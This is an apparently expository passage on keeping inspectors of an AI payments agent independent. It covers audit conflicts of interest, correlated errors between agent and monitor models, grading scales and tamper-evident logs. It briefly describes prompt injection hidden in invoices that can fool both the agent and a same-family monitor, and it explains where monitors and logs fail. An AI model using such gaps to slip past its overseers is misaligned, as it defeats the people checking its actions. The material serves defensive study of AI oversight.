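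A company could copy much of this for changes to suppliers' bank details. Someone outside the payments department could assign the inspector, and a second person could phone a random sample of the suppliers again. The approach would work less well for mismatched invoices, because honest inspectors can disagree about those, so differing verdicts are weaker evidence that one inspector has been lenient.

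### Factory auditors and their paymasters

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines the audits that global brands commission to check whether their suppliers' factories follow rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits.

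The study used 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations. Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory and found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand paid. They found 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before.

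The auditors' background also mattered. More experienced teams reported more violations, although each further year of experience added less. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses in audit skills reported about one more violation. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. All-male teams reported fewer violations than mixed or all-female teams, and the gap was about as large as the one between audits paid for by factories and audits paid for by brands.

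The study was observational, and nobody repeated the audits to check for missed violations, so a low count could mean a lenient auditor or a clean factory. The study removes some of that doubt by comparing each factory with itself and allowing for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next. Interviews also suggest that brands didn't decide who paid based on a factory's record. The study is decent evidence that payment and familiarity make auditors more lenient, but weak evidence about how many violations they miss.

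The effect of payment is much smaller than the change in Gujarat, though the two studies measure different things. One likely reason is that the factories in the payment study had less control over their auditors. The brands nearly always chose which factories to audit and who would pay, and the auditing company had reason to keep the brands happy too. In Gujarat, the plant both chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the result. If so, a company should worry at least as much about who chooses its inspector as about who pays.

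*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the factory study, concludes that organisations should not pay their own auditors and that auditors should rotate. Both studies give good support to the first recommendation. Rotation is cheap and probably helps, but a new auditor who depends on the same client has the same reason to please it, and Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest.

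### Boeing's staff as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its inspection and certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers. At Boeing, more than 1,000 people do this work, which includes approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting aircraft. They act for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Through this arrangement, the FAA gets inspectors who know the aircraft extremely well and would be hard to find elsewhere.

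Official reviews have repeatedly found that Boeing put pressure on these representatives. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure", according to The New Daily (2020), which reported on a congressional investigation of the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The same investigation found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to Business Jet Traveler.

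The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a defect in an alert that tells pilots when two sensors disagree about the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that the alert worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator, and more than 80% of the aircraft lacked it. Boeing decided it could leave the fix until 2020, and one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. Boeing did not brief the FAA on the defect until after the first crash, in October 2018.

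The representative may have been right about the danger, since an FAA board later found that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. But the alert was part of the approved design, so the rules required it to work on every aircraft. The representative could have made this judgment without any pressure, because someone who has spent a career at a company can sincerely share its view of which defects can wait.

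Other cases involved open pressure. In 2020, the FAA alleged that at least four managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had pressured or interfered with the agency's representatives (Claims Journal, *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers*, 2020). Boeing said it would not tolerate such pressure, and it reorganised the unit to give its members more protection.

A congressionally mandated expert panel reviewed the new arrangement in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024. The panel drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents. It found that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice, despite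 the new organisation chart. Supervisors with power over a unit member's pay and career also took part in the yearly review of that member's inspection work. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms to the unit were working, but Boeing supplied none.

FAA staff told the panel of cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the inspectors without consulting them. Inspectors who resist their employer need the regulator to back them, and these inspectors could not count on that support.

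The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). A year later, FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, while the panel was still at work. In one of them, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed one of its members to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The fines also covered hundreds of quality violations, yet they total far less than the price of one such aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports that Boeing's payment was not made public.

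These reviews show that the pressure was real and persistent, but they don't show how often it changed a verdict. Most respondents to the 2016 survey reported no pressure, and the member in the 2023–24 case had at least reached an unwelcome finding. The reviews also don't show that outsiders would have done better. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed the loss of a 737 MAX door plug in flight in January 2024 on Boeing's lapses and "ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA", in the words of Michigan Public (2025). In November 2026, the transport department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers, as the FAA was returning more certification authority to Boeing, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

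Boeing's inspectors had expertise, legal authority and written standards, which is more than most people who approve an agent's actions have, but Boeing still decided their pay. The most useful lesson for an agent pipeline is that a company with in-house inspectors should take decisions about their pay, promotion and dismissal away from anyone with a delivery target, and check that this has happened in practice.

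### Outside auditors for AI developers

The same question of independence has come up for the companies that build the most capable AI models. A company that builds an agent on such a model has to rely partly on what the model developer's auditors find.

Taxpayers fund government auditors such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profit auditors depend largely on grants and donations, and commercial auditors charge the developers they test. Commercial auditors have much the same incentives as auditors had under Gujarat's old terms. The other two kinds are better placed to be independent, though a government may want to please its domestic industry and a donor may own shares in a developer.

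In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies so that others could verify whether the companies were slowing work on more capable models. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collects reactions from people who do or study such evaluations.

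Some fear that the evaluators would become too friendly with the staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The factory study gives this worry some support, since even auditors who had only visited before reported slightly less.

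The other dispute is about who controls the report. Anthropic would keep the right to redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any such right gives up too much, and Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. Some redaction is surely necessary, because a public report shouldn't explain how to steal a model. But the developer shouldn't make the final decision on what to redact. A regulator or an agreed arbiter could read the full text and decide whether each cut is justified.

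Following the Gujarat model, developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could assign the auditors, set the fees and have a second team repeat some of the tests. This would be harder to run than the Gujarat scheme because there are only a few frontier developers and not many qualified auditors to assign at random. Repeat tests are also less straightforward than repeat pollution readings. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they are told the user is, and that their answers tended to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. Two honest teams could therefore get different results.

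### Whether outsiders know enough

The main objection to outside inspectors is that they know less than insiders and work more slowly. Chiodo acknowledges the knowledge problem, even though he worries about capture. He says that auditors mainly need access to people, so giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Speed also matters at a decision point. An outside inspector may not know that a certain supplier always splits its invoices, and may take days to find out.

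This objection is a good reason not to move every inspection outside the company, but it is a weak argument against letting outsiders control the terms. Inside knowledge helps only if the inspector is willing to act on it. The auditors in Gujarat reported far more accurately at plants under the new terms, although they had no more expertise than before. The returning factory auditors presumably knew the factories better than newcomers did, yet they reported fewer violations.

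Changing who pays inspectors would not make up for a lack of experts. Measuring smoke from a chimney is routine work for a trained technician, but judging a new AI model is not. A company also should not replace an insider who catches frauds with a more independent outsider who doesn't.

For the purchasing pipeline, it is usually sensible to split inspection between an in-house team and an outside firm. A team that knows the suppliers can release or hold each payment within minutes. The board's audit committee can appoint that team, set its pay and see every refusal that someone overruled. The committee can also choose the outside firm, which rechecks a random sample a week or two later, including payments that the team passed. The recheck comes too late to stop those payments, but the team can't know which ones the firm will pick.

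## Independence from the agent's own model and tools

Suppose the board's audit committee hires an outside firm to recheck the purchasing pipeline's payments, and the firm uses an AI model to do it. Nobody at the firm gains from paying a supplier on time. But if the firm uses the same model that runs the company's payments agent, it may make the same mistake on a fraudulent invoice, and the recheck would then miss the fraud.

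An AI system's substrate is the set of technical parts that it depends on and whose faults it inherits. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the word because there is no settled term. In it they include the underlying model, its fine-tuning data, the system's tools and connections to other systems, the guardrails that filter its inputs and outputs, and the computers that host it. Two systems share substrate to the extent that they have these parts in common, and systems built on different companies' models can still share some. For example, if both read invoices through software that drops the second page, neither will receive the bank details printed there.

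### Why the same model misses the same fault

A language model learns from its training what a normal invoice looks like and which excuses for a new bank account sound plausible. A second copy of the model has learned the same things, so a letter about a bank merger that persuades the agent to accept a new account number will probably persuade the copy too. A fraudster can exploit this through prompt injection, by hiding text in an invoice that tells the model to clear the exception. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an injection that hijacks an agent also tends to deceive a monitor from the same model family (one developer's line of related models).

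Two copies of the same model won't always give the same answer, because their output is partly random and their instructions may differ. An inspector told to look for fraud may catch something missed by an agent told to match amounts. How much a second copy adds therefore depends on how often both miss the same fault.

### The chance that both miss

Among faulty actions, such as fraudulent invoices, let p_A be the share that the agent misses and p_B the share that the inspector misses. If the misses are independent, the share that both miss is p_A p_B. The correlation ρ measures how far the misses coincide beyond that. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the inspector misses exactly the faults that the agent misses.

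To derive the formula, score each fraudulent invoice 1 for the agent if the agent misses it and 0 otherwise, and do the same for the inspector. The covariance of the two scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Their product is 1 only when both miss, so the covariance is Pr(both miss) − p_A p_B. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

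Pr(both miss) = p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1−p_A)p_B(1−p_B))

Suppose the agent and the inspector each miss 10% of fraudulent invoices. The square root is then 0.09, and the agent passes 100 out of 1,000 fraudulent invoices.

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Both miss | Frauds that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.44 | 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 | 4.96% | about 50 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | 100 |

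At a correlation of 0.44, an inspector that catches 90% of all frauds catches only about half of those the agent missed. A company that tested the inspector by itself would therefore overestimate how many frauds it would catch in the pipeline.

Low correlation isn't enough if the inspector is inaccurate. Suppose the agent still misses 10% of frauds, and the company can choose between an inspector that misses 5% and has a correlation of 0.44 with the agent, and one that misses 20% and has a correlation of 0.2. By the formula, 3.4% of frauds would get past both the agent and the first inspector, compared with 4.4% for the agent and the second. The company should choose the more accurate inspector here, even though its mistakes are more correlated with the agent's.

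### Nine judges, about two votes

Adding more AI inspectors runs into the same problem. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Their average verdict then varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

n_eff = n/(1+(n−1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from all over the country. For nine reviewers with ρ = 0.44, it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52 ≈ 1.99. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so a thousand reviewers with the same correlation would count as fewer than 2.3 independent reviewers.

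Those values match the results from a real panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). In one task, the models chose the better of two answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.44. In the main task, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors in this task had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

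On the main task, the panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%. If the nine judges had erred independently, their majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected from independent errors. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

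Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" on the main task are debatable. But the judges were just as correlated when choosing between two answers, where the right choice was known and the panel got 92.7% right. A bigger difference from inspection is that Kohli's panel took majority votes, while a company could hold a payment whenever any one of nine reviewers objects. The company would then get more false alarms, and it would need to know how often all nine reviewers miss a fault, which can't be worked out from the average correlation between pairs of judges.

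Kohli also estimates that, on the sentence tasks, panels of people carry about twice as many independent votes as the models. The estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable, but it suggests that adding a person to a panel may help more than adding a tenth model.

### Whether another company's model is different enough

Choosing an inspector model from a different developer helps, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different developers. If a company upgrades both its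 agent and its inspector, they may therefore miss fewer faults in total, but a larger share of the faults they still miss may be the same ones.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to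 8.9%.

Part of the explanation is that two of the families each contained only one model, a relatively weak one, which could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, mixing families gained at most about one percentage point. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing an inspector would gain more by testing several candidates alongside its agent than by picking one because of who made it.

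The evidence for mixing model families is stronger when one model checks another's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models to test how well models check answers to puzzles, mathematics and factual questions. Checking improved the results most when the checker came from a different family and least when a model checked itself. Models that were better at answering questions were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking probably added so little partly because the strongest models already check themselves as they work, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Qwen3 models, for example, did so in 96% of their answers.

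The two studies differ mainly in what the models judged. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models the same fixed claims, while Lu and colleagues gave the checker another model's answer, which is closer to inspecting an agent. Lu and colleagues also included models checking themselves, where the danger seems greatest. Together, the studies give a company good reason not to use the agent's own model as its inspector, and weaker reason to expect much from a rival's model unless the company has tested the pair.

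Giving a second copy of the same model a new prompt seems to add little independence. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let groups of three or five programs vote on the right output. Voting achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the prompt or the programming language.

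A company can estimate the error correlation between its own agent and inspector by planting known faults and counting how many both miss. Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial test for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The tester asks both models whether a bank account belongs to the supplier, and separately whether it doesn't. If both models say yes to both questions, they have made the same mistake. In the experiments, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. But if both models accept a forgery and answer consistently, there is no contradiction to find, so passing this test doesn't show that an inspector is independent.

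### When a model judges its own work

A model may also judge its own work too kindly, which is a separate problem from two models missing the same errors. Pombal, Rei and Martins tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using pass-or-fail criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. GPT-5 judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly overall, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code it had written itself as failing code from an unrelated model. On a simpler set of instructions, such as "no commas", the bias was clear for only two of the twelve judges. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

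A ratio like 20 probably overstates the favouritism, because GPT-5 often can't see the faults in code it gets wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by comparing judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's answers, and only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found that stronger models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge was bad at the task itself.

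Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found no clear self-preference in a large earlier experiment. Five models had chosen between a description by a person and one by a model, and on average they favoured their own text by a statistically insignificant 1.9 percentage points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company whose business depends on how AI systems describe brands. In the same data, all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If models share a preference for model-written text, replacing the inspector's model with another won't remove it.

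It hardly matters to the company whether an inspector passes a fraud out of partiality or ignorance, but the remedy depends on the cause. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias.

Where the inspector sees the action matters more. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge code and tool use. The models missed more risky or incorrect actions when the action appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when it appeared as material for review in a new one. Telling a model that the action was its own had no such effect. A company that has to use one model for both jobs should at least have the harness open a new conversation for each inspection, which takes almost no extra work.

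### Grading three kinds of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three scales, including the 0-to-3 scale for principal independence. The substrate scale grades how little the inspector shares with the agent, and the evidence scale grades how hard the records would be to falsify.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team that runs the agent | Same model and version, prompts, tools, guardrails and hosting | The agent's own account |
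| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, and at most a shared cloud | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A body that another party appoints and pays | No shared learned part, and separate access to the data | Records from verified secure hardware |

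The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this "weakest link" rule by imagining someone who wants an undeserved approval and needs only one way to get it. A captured inspector will grant the approval, a copy of the agent's model will miss what the agent missed, and false records will make the approval look justified. An inspector appointed by a regulator therefore still gets 0 overall if it runs the agent's model on the agent's own account of events.

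If a vendor won't disclose which model its product uses, the substrate grade can't be higher than 1, because "unknown is not independent". The Google and Writer models show why this rule is sensible. A person who redoes a check without AI counts as grade 3 for that check, because people share none of the listed parts with the agent. AI systems may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person who can withhold approval must issue the final opinion.

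The substrate scale rests on a common-cause model, which reliability engineers use for backup equipment that fails together. Each shared part has some chance of making every reviewer who depends on it miss the same fault. If these chances are γ_1, γ_2 and so on, the chance that at least one shared part causes such a miss is:

γ = 1 − (1−γ_1)(1−γ_2)…

If none does, each reviewer still misses the fault independently with probability q. One reviewer's miss rate is therefore p = γ + (1−γ)q, and the chance that k reviewers all miss is:

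γ + (1−γ)q^k

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change γ, which is about 4.6% for a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.44. Under this model, any number of reviewers who share the same parts would still pass about 4.6% of faults, while two independent reviewers would pass 1%.

The ratio γ/p, which engineers call the beta factor, is the share of a reviewer's misses that have a common cause. It is 0.46 here, while the expected range under IEC 61508 is roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for electronic systems deliberately designed to differ from one another. Using several AI vendors therefore seems to give much less diversity than safety engineers are used to.

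### What the 8.9% and 51.6% mean

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the model to estimate how often an inspection would catch and report a fault that the agent missed. They assume that an inspector reports 60%, 90% or 100% of what it catches at principal grades 1, 2 and 3, and they give grade 0 no credit. They set the beta factor at 0.90, 0.70, 0.46 and 0.05 for substrate grades 0 to 3. If the agent and the inspector each miss 10% of faults, the inspector catches about 10%, 29%, 51% and 86% of the agent's misses at those four substrate grades. They count a fault that leaves no trace in the records as undetected.

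An outside firm that uses the agent's model family (principal grade 2, substrate grade 0) surfaces 8.9% of the agent's misses in its worst category of fault (0.9 × 9.9%). An in-house team with principal grade 1 and substrate grade 3 surfaces 51.6% (0.6 × 85.93%).

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated both percentages from the declared parameters. They did not plant faults, run an agent or observe an inspection, so the percentages are not measurements of a real agent. Only the 0.46 comes from data on language models, and those models were Kohli's judges, not inspectors. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the magnitudes as "artefacts of the chosen values".

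In this comparison, substrate grade 3 means models from several vendors combined with a fixed rule. An in-house team that only switched to another vendor's model would have grade 2, and its figure would be about 31%. The calculation ignores anything the firm's own staff might notice. If its accountants phoned suppliers about new bank details, the firm would surely find more than 8.9% of the frauds.

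The outside firm's low figure depends mostly on the assumption that two systems running the same model share 90% of their misses. If they shared about 65%, the firm would match an in-house team using another vendor's model. Existing measurements don't show which figure is closer. In Kohli's main task, models from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 for models from different developers. But the same-developer pairs were different models, and two copies of one model are probably more alike. An in-house team with a different model would plausibly find more than an outside firm with the agent's model, but the nearly sixfold gap is not established.

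### Hard cases and uncertain grades

An inspector that uses a different model can still make the same mistakes as the agent, because some cases are hard for everyone. In a classic 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write a missile-defence program from the same specification, without communicating. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, largely because different students made mistakes in the same geometric calculations.

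In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They tested 48 programs written by agents that varied in model, software and programming language. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An unclear payment policy could similarly mislead an AI agent, a rival's model and an experienced clerk.

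This is a gap in the common-cause model, which assumes, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, that reviewers with no shared parts have a correlation of zero. Removing shared parts can prevent only the misses that those parts cause. A company that still has many coinciding misses afterwards should check its own instructions for ambiguity.

A second reviewer can still help despite hard cases. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

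The 4.6% floor on panel performance is also less certain than the formula suggests, because the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how often a larger group fails together. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the numerical study, showed that a model with no floor can fit the same miss rate and correlation. In that model, some faults are harder than others, but none is certain to defeat every reviewer. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that under this model three reviewers would all miss 3.20% of faults rather than 4.65%, and nine would all miss 0.94% rather than 4.64%. They now treat 4.6% as the highest floor consistent with the data.

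Kohli's counts also suggest that the true floor is lower. The common-cause model, given the error rates and correlation in the main task, predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on about 16% of items. They were all wrong on 5.1%, which is still far more than independence predicts. A large panel of similar models may therefore be more useful than the common-cause model implies, though it would still be expensive for the few extra opinions it adds.

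Nobody has calibrated the grades against one another, so nothing shows that a 2 for payment arrangements and a 2 for substrate protect a company equally well. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own figures, the in-house team has an overall grade of 1 because of its reporting line, yet its modelled detection is 51.6%, higher than the 45.8% for an inspector with grade 2 on all three scales. Modelled detection for overall grade 1 ranges from 0% to 51.6%.

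Averaging the three grades would be worse than taking the lowest. The average overstated the modelled worst-case protection in 92% of the 64 possible grade combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. A company should record all three grades and use the lowest to decide what to fix first, but it shouldn't choose between two inspectors on the overall grade alone.

### When a fixed rule beats another model

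Replacing the second model with a simple program is often the best way to keep the inspector from repeating the agent's mistakes. A deterministic rule always gives the same answer for the same data. For example, a rule can compare an invoice number with every number the company has already paid, or hold any payment to a bank account that changed in the past 30 days. Such a rule shares no training data with the agent, and a persuasive letter or an instruction hidden in an invoice has no effect on a program that only compares account numbers.

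The 30-day rule is a better check than another model if it catches more of the fraudulent invoices that the agent misses. In the example with a correlation of 0.44, another model catches about half of them. If the agent passes 100 fraudulent invoices and 70 of them ask for payment to a recently changed account, the rule stops those 70, while the model stops about 50. The rule misses the other 30. It also delays payments to honest suppliers who have changed banks, so the company needs someone to clear those payments quickly.

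Rules work best where checking is easier than doing. Lu and colleagues found that models checked Sudoku solutions and mathematics more successfully than factual answers, because checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. Matching an invoice to an order is like checking a Sudoku solution, and a program can do it exactly. Pombal and colleagues' coding test suggests that a model should not be used for such checks, since GPT-5 sometimes passed its own code on criteria that the code had failed and a program could have checked. Deciding whether a consultant's vague report was worth $45,000 is more like checking a factual answer, and no simple rule can decide it.

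A rule can detect only the problems its author anticipated. If a supplier bills for work that nobody did, and the order, delivery note and invoice all agree, a matching rule will approve the payment every time. Another model might flag the payment because the delivery note is suspiciously short.

The rule can also share the agent's faults, even though it doesn't use the agent's model. If both get their data through a connection that returns only the latest 100 invoices, neither will find a duplicate from last year. The person who set up the agent may also write the rule from the same mistaken instructions. A rule copied from the outdated procedure in *TRACE* would have passed the $45,000 invoice, just as the agent did. Someone else should write the rule from the current policy, and the rule should read the supplier and payment records directly.

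## Access to evidence the agent cannot alter

An inspector who answers only to the audit committee and shares no software with the payments agent can still release a fraudulent payment if all the evidence comes from the agent. For example, the agent asks for approval to pay a supplier $9,000 and reports that the invoice matches the order and that the supplier confirmed its new bank account by phone. The inspector finds that the report meets the company's requirements and releases the money. The inspector has checked only whether the report is consistent, and would have released the money even if nobody had phoned the supplier.

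The agent may have made an honest mistake, such as taking an email from the fraudster as confirmation or assuming that another agent had made the call. Its note will contain the same mistake, so reading the note carefully will hardly help an inspector who reads nothing else.

Access is how much the inspector can see, integrity depends on who could have changed the material, and coverage depends on what the material leaves out. An inspector who can log in to every system the agent uses has excellent access, but the evidence has poor integrity if the agent can edit those systems. A sealed copy of only an invoice's first page has good integrity but poor coverage. Ghanem and Al-Bander make much the same distinction. Even an auditor who can look inside the model has weak evidence if the provider could have altered the records.

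### From the agent's word to sealed hardware

Ghanem and Al-Bander use an evidence scale alongside their principal and substrate scales. It grades how far the agent, its provider and the company operating it could have altered the inspector's records unnoticed.

At grade 0, the inspector has only the agent's own account. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a procurement agent that writes a monthly "controls attestation" about the exceptions it found. If the agent leaves one out, the inspector has nothing to compare the attestation with. They think most dashboards today offer only the agent's account, though they give no count. The account can still help the inspector decide where to look. For example, if a note mentions a phone call, the inspector can check that call.

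Grade 1 evidence is a log that the provider controls and the agent has no permission to edit, such as the harness's log of tool calls. An inspector can now notice that the note mentions a phone call that isn't in the log. But an administrator can still rewrite the log. If a dishonest employee deletes the line in which the agent flagged the new bank account, the inspector will find no exception in the log.

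Grade 2 adds signatures and an outside witness. The software that runs each tool signs the entry with a secret key, so anyone without the key who alters the entry will break the signature. Whoever holds the key could still change an old entry and sign it again, which is why the log also needs a witness. The logging software computes a hash of each entry, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. It then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For four payments with hashes h₁ to h₄:

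root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The provider sends the root to an outsider, such as the company's bank, which keeps it with the date. To check the third payment, the inspector recomputes h₃, combines it with h₄, combines the result with H(h₁, h₂), and compares the final value with the bank's copy. If anyone has changed the payment since, the two won't match. The check takes one more hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a million payments requires about 20 hashes. A similar comparison between yesterday's root and today's shows whether the provider has only added entries or also changed old ones.

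The provider can still record a phone call that never happened, sign the entry and send the root to the witness. Every later check will succeed. The provider can also change any entry that the latest root doesn't cover. If roots go out at midnight, an inspector who releases a payment at noon may have relied on an entry that the provider changes by the evening. For irreversible payments, the harness should therefore send the root to the witness before it requests the verdict.

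Grade 3 makes it much harder to invent log entries. Some processors have a sealed area where a program can run and the machine's owner cannot alter it. The processor issues a signed report, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the program and its settings. The inspector compares this hash with the published one, confirms that the key used to sign the log belongs to the sealed program, and then repeats the grade 2 checks. If the provider swapped in a program that invents phone calls, its hash would not match the published one.

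| Tampering | Agent's own account (0) | Provider's log (1) | Signed and witnessed log (2) | Attested hardware (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its record | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The operator or provider rewrites the log later | Undetectable | Undetectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| The provider invents an entry before signing it | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable | Detectable |
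| Someone compromises the secure hardware | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable | Undetectable |

No grade of evidence guarantees that a document's contents are true. If a fraudster sends a forged bank letter, attested hardware will preserve an exact record of it.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an inspection by the weakest record its verdict depends on, using the same weakest-link reasoning as for their overall grade. A payment entry from attested hardware therefore doesn't help much if the only evidence of the phone call is the agent's note. They provisionally suggest at least grade 1 for low-risk uses, grade 2 for high-risk ones and grade 3 where safety is critical.

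In the purchasing pipeline, an easier first step is for the inspector to open the original invoice in the mail system, look up the supplier's record, and phone the supplier on a number that was on file before the change. As long as the agent can't edit those sources, they are better evidence about the bank account than any log of the agent's actions. The log is still worth having, because an auditor who arrives six months later can't repeat the phone call.

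### A valid record of part of a page

Even a record that no one has altered can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report measurements from a provider of verification infrastructure that graded its own systems. Its instrument had read 3,413 public web addresses and stored a hash of what each one returned. For 74 addresses, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the instrument's limit. Those pages almost certainly continued past that point, so the hashes were correct but covered only the beginning of each page. Having the hashes signed, witnessed and attested would not have changed that. Another eight responses had the same problem in compressed form, so the provider excluded 82 addresses, or 2.4%.

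The provider also found 298 pages whose hash had changed between two readings. In 294 of them, the old and new versions had the same number of bytes, so comparing only lengths would have missed nearly every change. A fraudster who swaps one account number in an invoice for another of the same length may well leave the file size unchanged.

Because raising the evidence grade wouldn't fix either problem, Ghanem and Al-Bander add a separate rule. Each record a verdict depends on must state its scope: whether the reading finished, what larger set the record came from, and what was excluded and why. If it doesn't, the inspector may draw conclusions only about the part the instrument read.

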